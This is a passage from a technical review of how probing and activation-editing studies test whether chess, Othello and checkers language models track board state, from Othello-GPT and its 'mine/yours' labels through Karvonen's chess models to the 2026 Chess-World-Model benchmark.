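| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for about 47 percent of squares. The paper also gives 52.95 percent in a passage on error rates, but this seems to be the accuracy of the same guess, since the two figures add up to about 100 percent.

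Training on random games lowered the linear probe's error by only about 6 percentage points, but the nonlinear probe's by almost 24. On an untrained network, adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped. The nonlinear probe therefore can't have learned to replay a game from just any activations that preserve some information about the moves. It might still do part of the computation, though, because a trained network could store intermediate results that an untrained one lacks, and the probe could complete the calculation from those.

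Li, Nye and Andreas found a similar gap in accuracy between a linear probe and a trained decoder, but their decoder also received more of the activations. The Othello-GPT study used the same vector as input to its linear and nonlinear probes, so the difference in accuracy comes from the probes alone.

With an error of 1.7 percent per square, the nonlinear probe would get all 64 squares right in about a third of positions (0.983⁶⁴) if errors were independent. The true share could be higher if the errors cluster in a few difficult positions. State EM, the strict measure from the beaker study, would have given the true share, but Li and colleagues report accuracy by square.

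The nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3 percent after the first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh, then rose to 4.6 percent after the last. The network seems to compute the board state over several layers. The adapted plots also show that probes decoded a square best when its content had stayed the same for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues interpret this as a delay before the model represents a change, followed later by some forgetting.

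They also plotted the probes' weights, drawing each square as a point and connecting neighbouring squares with lines. For the trained networks, the plot looks somewhat like a board. But a jumbled version of the grid appears even for the untrained network, so the plot is much weaker evidence than the error rates. Like Feldman and Bucchiarone's map of chess squares, it shows only which squares are neighbours.

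### Why black and white were the wrong labels

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda suspected that the model might instead store simpler features linearly, and that the nonlinear probe calculated the colours from them. He looked for these features in individual neurons during a weekend project of about 20 hours.

He noticed that some neurons were active on every second move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This makes sense if the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

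A short calculation shows why this defeats a linear probe trained on black and white. For a given disc, let *m* be 1 if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose that a linear score *am* + *bt* + *d* is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Then:

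- The two cases with a black disc require *a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0. Adding them gives *d* > 0.
- The two cases with a white disc require *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0. Adding them gives *d* < 0.

No *d* can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with two hidden units can solve the problem, because ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda thinks the original nonlinear probe learned something like this. He also found that a linear probe trained only on odd-numbered or only on even-numbered moves was almost perfectly accurate, which fits the explanation because *t* is constant within each set.

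Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. Wattenberg had also worked on the original study. They used the model that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, and changed only the labels, from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty. At its best layer, each probe was correct for the following share of squares:

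| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probe for black and white did little more than recognise empty squares. About 53 percent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76.5 percent. A linear probe trained on the new labels was more accurate than the nonlinear probe trained on the old ones. It classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, which would give about 77 percent of boards with no errors if its errors were independent.

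Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34 to 37 percent for a linear probe on an untrained network. This is puzzling because always answering "empty" would score higher, and Li and colleagues had found about 73 percent with the old labels. The low figures may be error rates, or may come from a probe trained on a different network. The main result doesn't depend on them, since it can be compared with another baseline: always choosing the most common content for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8 percent.

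Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) confirmed this in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, using models they trained themselves. Their linear probes were at most 75.8 percent accurate with the labels "black" and "white", and up to 99.5 percent accurate with "mine" and "yours".

The result shows that a linear probe can fail because of the labels it is given. Li and colleagues had chosen the labels that a person looking at a board would choose, and their probe's failure reflected that choice as much as the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate this with a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula.

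Researchers can reduce the risk by testing several sets of labels, including ones that follow from the model's own task. Othello-GPT has to find legal moves for the player whose turn it is, which depends on where each player's discs are. There is an early hint of the same problem in the beaker study, where BART's linear probe did much worse when lists of amounts and colours replaced sentences.

The new labels strengthen the original claim that the activations encode the board, because a linear probe has much less ability to calculate the board by itself than a nonlinear one. They also helped explain parts of the model's calculation. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer collect the moves played so far, which is enough to identify the empty squares with 98.9 percent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

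### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probe to guide their interventions. Suppose they want the model to treat a white disc on E6 as black. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the list of moves up to a chosen layer and take the vector *x* at the latest move.
2. They calculate the probe's loss *L*, which is high while the probe still gives a low probability to a black disc on E6. They then shift the vector in small steps that reduce this loss: *x′* = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *α* sets the size of each step.
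3. They let the model compute the next layer from the changed vector and repeat the edit there, up to the last layer.
4. They count the legal moves on the changed board, *N*, and compare these moves with the model's *N* most probable ones.

Step 3 repeats the edit because one edit may not be enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, and the change persisted only after further edits.

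The number of errors in a position is the number of illegal moves among the model's top *N* plus the number of legal moves missing from that top *N*. It equals 2*N*(1 − R-precision), where R-precision is the measure used for chess. The table gives the average number of errors in 1,000 test cases of each kind. The "without edit" column compares the model's original predictions with the moves that are legal on the changed board.

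| Study and type of change | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one illegal move in every 17 positions. In the second row, the changed board can't arise from any legal game, so the model can't have memorised which moves are legal there.

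The prediction is also much more specific than in the beaker experiment, which a model could pass by avoiding any recently mentioned beaker. Changing one disc in Othello makes some moves legal and others illegal, often several squares away. A general disturbance of the activations is very unlikely to produce exactly these changes.

Gradient edits, unlike the swapped beaker vectors, can produce activations that the model never normally computes. Nanda was wary of the method for this reason, although he considered the results strong evidence. An edit could also change other squares by accident. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this, but it brought no clear improvement.

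Nanda and colleagues then showed that a much simpler edit works as well. For each square, the linear probe provides one direction in the space of activations for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". They added the direction for the desired content to the activations at each layer, with no repeated optimisation:

*x′* = *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the chosen direction.

These interventions also show where high probe accuracy can be misleading. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the predictions responded mainly to edits in the middle layers. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although probe accuracy was near its peak there. In a one-layer model, a linear probe could decode much of the board, but editing this information didn't change the predicted moves as expected. That model still made legal moves about 95 percent of the time.

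Even the full model may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the linear probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer whose activations gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. The board representation still affected the model's predictions after move 30, because editing it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

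Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares influence a particular prediction. They changed the discs one by one and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, nearly all the influence came from the discs that make the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other discs mattered too, which is consistent with the model having learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

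### The three studies compared

The table summarises the main design of each study. The chess study had no causal test because its authors never examined the activations.

| | Toshniwal and colleagues | Li, Nye and Andreas | Li, Hopkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Up to 200,000 human chess games | 3,657 texts about beakers and 4,000 game transcripts about rooms | 20 million random Othello games, or about 112,000 human ones |
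| Model | Causal transformer with 12 layers, trained from scratch | BART and T5, pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned | Causal transformer with 8 layers, trained from scratch |
| Test | Prompts with a starting square or piece type | Linear or bilinear probe on the mentions of an entity | Linear and nonlinear probes on the vector at the latest move |
| Baseline | Random choice among legal answers | Untrained network, unchanged initial state, most common answer | Untrained network, always "empty" |
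| Causal evidence | None | Swapping the vectors of one beaker's description | Editing one disc across several layers, including on impossible boards |

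## How chess models were tested after Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT's clearest results came from the version trained on 20 million random games. Results were much weaker for the version trained on human games. This matters because most data that people want a model to learn from isn't random. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human-game version had trained on too few games, so he turned to chess, where billions of human games are available online.

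Karvonen trained two transformers from random weights on 16 million games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. They predict one character at a time in SAN text with move numbers, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The "N" in "Nf3" identifies the piece as a knight, which a model trained on UCI notation would have to infer, but the model still has to work out which knight moved.

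About 99.6 percent of the smaller model's moves and 99.8 percent of the larger model's moves were legal. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games in a sample matched a game in the training data.

### Reading all 64 squares

Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square and layer. Each probe classifies its square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side. Following the finding that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", he trained one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. The probes for White use the activations at the full stop after the move number, just before the model starts to write the move.

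| Model | Squares correct after training (%) | Squares correct without training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1 | 75.0 |
| 16 layers | 99.6 | 74.7 |

An untrained network probably scores this high because many squares are empty or usually hold the same piece. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would identify every square correctly on about 77 percent of boards for the larger model and 56 percent for the smaller one.

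The prompts that Toshniwal and colleagues used in 2021 could locate only pieces that were able to move, and left out pawns and the waiting player's pieces. Karvonen's probes cover all of these. They also help show whether a chess model keeps a record of the board or searches the list of moves once a prompt names a square, which the prompts couldn't show. The probes decode almost every square from a single vector before the model has written any part of its move. A model that searched only for the piece it needed would not have the rest of the board in that vector. This doesn't show that the same is true of the 2021 model, which trained on at most 200,000 games in a different notation.

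Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, also reports a linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' turns. It got 86 percent of squares right, compared with 98 to 99 percent for the probes trained on one player's turns. The same change of labels had made a bigger difference in Othello, where the linear probe for black and white reached only 75 percent. One likely reason is that a chess piece's location often indicates its colour (a pawn on e2 is almost always white), whereas an Othello disc can change colour many times.

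Probes on the smaller model were most accurate at layer 6, but probes on the larger model didn't reach a similar accuracy until layer 12. Karvonen takes this as a sign that the network calculates several things in parallel instead of working out the whole board before choosing a move.

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) reports a similar test on checkers. Linear probes classified about 87 percent of the playable squares correctly, compared with 76 percent when run on an untrained network. A model trained on random games made very few legal moves, yet probes could decode its board just as well, so probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model uses the information.

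### Removing a piece

To test whether his chess models use the board, Karvonen deleted pieces from their activations in 5,000 positions. In each position, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He then subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction for "my pawn" on that square from the activations, much as Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT. He left the list of moves unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the changed model's probabilities and checked whether they were legal on the original board and on a board without the pawn. The table shows the percentage of legal moves.

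| Activations and board | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, original board | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Unchanged, board without the piece | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Edited, board without the piece | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Edited, original board | 81.8 | 85.4 |

The rise from about 41 to over 90 percent is less specific than it looks, because most of the other pieces' moves are legal with or without the deleted piece. A model could therefore score high just by not moving that piece. The beaker experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas had a similar weakness.

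The last two rows provide better evidence. For the larger model, the share of legal moves is 6.6 percentage points higher on the board without the piece than on the original one. So at least 6.6 percent of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen move from d3 to the vacated square c2. For the smaller model, the minimum is 8.6 percent. Avoiding the pawn would not produce such moves, which suggests that the edit also changed how the model treats the other pieces.

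After the edit, about 8 percent of the larger model's moves were still illegal on the new board. In Karvonen's example, deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. The edits to Othello-GPT seem to have worked better, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues compared the model's top predictions with the full set of legal moves, while Karvonen drew moves at random, which sometimes selects an unlikely one.

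Karvonen concludes that language models can also form world models from games played by humans. His experiment supports this for chess, but it doesn't show that the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games failed for lack of data, because the game and the notation changed along with the number of training games.

### An estimate of the players' skill

In human games, unlike random ones, the next move depends partly on the players' skill, so a model can improve its predictions by estimating that skill. Karvonen trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish White players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe on the larger model was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

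He had first tried to predict the exact rating. The average error was 150 points, but the error of a probe on an untrained network averaged only 215, because most players in the data have similar ratings. Leaving out players with mid-range ratings made the difference between the trained and untrained networks easier to see.

For the intervention, Karvonen used contrastive activations as well as the probe's directions. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

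*v* = mean(*h* in strong games) − mean(*h* in weak games).

Adding *v* to the activations should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. The models played 5,000 games in each setting against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. In half of the settings, games began after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
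|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence by themselves, since many kinds of damage would make a model play worse. But when Karvonen added the vector, the larger model won 2.6 times as many of the games that began with random moves, which damage can't easily explain. The model must have had some ability it was not using.

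Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. In 2020, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog had offered the same explanation for the GPT-2 chess program's blunders. If this explanation is right, a blunder doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost track of the board. Karvonen acknowledges that the probe could be detecting something mostly correlated with skill, so the vector may not represent skill itself.

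### The 2021 prompts as a standard test

The prompts also remained in use. Toshniwal and his three co-authors contributed to BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models that includes their ending-square task. That version of the task uses both real and artificial games, grouped by length.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) used this task in *ChessGPT* to evaluate a text model they had trained on chess. They started with RedPajama, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on millions of games, along with chess books, articles and forum posts. They also tested whether the model could write out the whole board in Forsyth–Edwards notation (FEN), a one-line description of a chess position.

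The table gives their results for real games as percentages. The first two columns show how often the model gave a legal ending square. The last two show how similar its description of the board was to the correct one.

| Game length | Ending square, RedPajama | Ending square, ChessGPT | Whole board from UCI, ChessGPT | Whole board from SAN, ChessGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 23.2 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
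| Medium | 38.2 | 97.7 | 89.9 | 94.8 |
| Long | 51.9 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 95.4 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that tracking the whole board is harder than tracking a single piece, but the two scores measure different things. For the whole board, they counted how many characters would have to change to correct the model's answer, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. This measure is lenient. The starting position takes 56 characters in FEN, and leaving out the knight on g1 changes only one of them, so that answer would still score about 98 percent.

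Their conclusion still holds for long games. A perfect description scores 100 percent, so the share of perfect descriptions can't be higher than the average similarity. With UCI input, at most 85.7 percent of the descriptions were perfect, and the true share could be far lower. ChessGPT gave a legal ending square 98.1 percent of the time.

Feng and colleagues had also trained ChessGPT to convert move lists to FEN and to predict legal moves, as part of a set of 1.9 million chess examples. Its results therefore reflect what a model can learn from labelled states, not only what it picks up from moves, as with the text models trained on descriptions of the beakers. ChessGPT did worse on the artificial games, where 92.8 to 94.6 percent of its ending squares were legal.

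Oddly, RedPajama's scores improved as the games got longer. A longer list of moves contains more examples to imitate, which may help a model that tracks little of the board.

Later tests asked models for the whole position. According to Walker and Lyons, Cooper (2025) asked existing language models to reconstruct the exact final board from a list of moves. Harang and colleagues (2025) also asked for the position, but scored it by comparing the legal continuations from the predicted position with those from the true one, so an error lowered the score only if it affected which moves could follow.

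### Attention inside the 2021 model

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar examined the chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained. They ran it on the first 20 tokens (five moves by each player) of each of 1,000 games and averaged the attention of each of its 144 heads.

Davis and Sukthankar sorted 37 of the model's attention heads into four regular patterns. Most of these heads are in the first seven layers. The 20 heads with the most common pattern attend to the full moves of one player, either the player whose turn it is or the opponent. Nanda and colleagues had found heads that divide moves the same way in the first layer of Othello-GPT. Such heads could help a chess model distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, but they deliberately did not study how the model represents the board.

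They also studied at which layer the model's choice of move emerges. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the intermediate vector to get a score for every token. By layer 9, these scores were close to the final ones, with a median cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 92 percent. The final choice among several plausible moves typically emerged in the last three layers.

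These results describe how information moves through the network, but they don't show whether the network represents the board. In the opening, a model can rely heavily on common sequences of moves. Averaging over 1,000 games also hides attention that depends on the position in a particular game, which a test of state tracking would need to measure. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that the attention of three heads in the last layer depends on the position, because their average attention is spread out and has no clear pattern.

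### What the 99 percent in the Othello study measures

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained both versions that had been pretrained on text and versions that had not. After training on the full set of about 23.8 million random games, all of them chose an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. Pretraining on text often made the results worse, especially when the models were trained on few games.

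The study also helps separate the effect of random play from the effect of the number of games, which Li and colleagues had not done. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves for the models without earlier training on text. The ranges cover all seven models.

| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| About 113,000 human or 200,000 random | 3.6–5.7 | 13.6–21.2 |

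When the numbers of training games were similar, the models trained on random play made more illegal moves, so the very low error rate of the original version trained on random play seems to depend on its huge training set. The comparison is inexact because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and random positions may be harder.

Yuan and Søgaard's best-known figure is an accuracy of up to 99 percent in "unsupervised grounding", which they measured by comparing the activations of one model with those of another. This figure is easy to confuse with the results of Li and colleagues or Nanda and colleagues, who trained probes to predict what is on each square.

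Suppose that two models process the same moves and produce the vectors *F*₁ and *F*₂. The researchers look for a single linear map *W* that makes

‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖

as small as possible, and then measure the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and those of the second model. In the supervised version, the training uses matching positions from the same games. The unsupervised version has no matched pairs. A second network tries to tell which model a vector came from, and the map learns to make this impossible before further refinement.

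Yuan and Søgaard describe the 99 percent figure as a model's ability to identify the right board positions without labels. Their main comparison reports cosine similarities of 69.2 to 97.2 percent between pairs of models. None of these scores measures the share of squares with the correct disc.

High similarity between two models' vectors is also weak evidence that either model has tracked the board. The vectors come from the last layer, just before the models predict a move, so two models with similar predictions may have similar vectors whatever method they use. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral reached 97.2 percent similarity on random games, although both chose illegal moves about a third of the time.

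Yuan and Søgaard also report that the tokens for neighbouring squares often have similar vectors. Like the earlier maps of chess and Othello squares, this similarity reflects the fixed layout of the board, not the discs on it. They consider their evidence stronger than that of the earlier Othello studies because it avoids the weaknesses of probes. But it includes neither a direct comparison with the true board nor edits that change the predicted moves, the two things that made the earlier studies convincing.

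### Recovering the full state of a game

*Chess-World-Model*, the 2026 benchmark by Walker and Lyons, scores models on the full position after every move. Its training data come from 10 million human games on Lichess, and each move in UCI notation is a single token. The 75 labels that a model has to predict are:

- 64 for the contents of the squares
- 1 for whose turn it is
- 4 for the castling rights that each side still has
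- 2 for a possible en passant capture, a special pawn capture allowed for only one turn
- 4 for two counters, the moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move

This definition of state is broader than the one behind the 2021 prompts, which focused on where the pieces stand. Castling rights and en passant mattered in the 2021 ending-square task only when they affected which answers were legal. A model doesn't need the counters to make a legal move, but they matter for draw rules and for a complete description of the game.

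Walker and Lyons compared a causal transformer with three newer recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. Like the LSTM in the 2021 tests, these networks update a fixed-size summary after each move. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers struggle with state tracking and that some recurrent designs are better suited to it.

The table shows how often all 75 labels were correct, in percent. The last column is the only one limited to the contents of the squares. Sizes are approximate parameter counts.

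| Network | Human games, 8 million | Human games, 40 million | Random games of human length, 40 million | Full random games, 40 million | Full random games, 40 million, squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 99.95 | 96.6 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 99.96 | 98.7 | 61.2 | 87.4 |

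The recurrent networks were much better at small sizes, but on human games the difference almost disappeared at 40 million parameters. Memorisation doesn't explain the high scores. About 17 percent of the game beginnings in the human test also appeared in the training data, but the largest models were right at least 99.9 percent of the time on the rest.

The random games show larger differences. They are harder partly because they are longer, averaging 328 moves, counting each player's turn, compared with 69 for the human games. Walker and Lyons therefore also tested random games cut to human lengths. Scores rose sharply but remained lower than on human games. Unfamiliar positions and greater length both seem to cause errors.

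The networks' ranking depends on how state is defined. On full random games, Gated DeltaNet ranks last when all 75 labels are scored but second when only the squares are. It got both counters right in only 65.9 percent of positions, so its low overall score comes more from errors in counting moves than from errors in locating pieces.

The recurrent networks' lead doesn't contradict the 2021 results, in which the LSTM did worse than the transformer. The leading networks have newer designs than the LSTM, and they received the correct state after every move of 10 million games. The LSTM was trained only to predict moves, on at most 200,000 games.

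One explanation Toshniwal and colleagues gave for their model's illegal moves was that keeping track of all the other pieces remains difficult. On human games, a six-layer transformer, half as deep as theirs, recovered the full state almost perfectly when trained on correct states. The architecture therefore probably did not limit the 2021 model on human games. More likely causes are its smaller training set, its training only on moves, or both.
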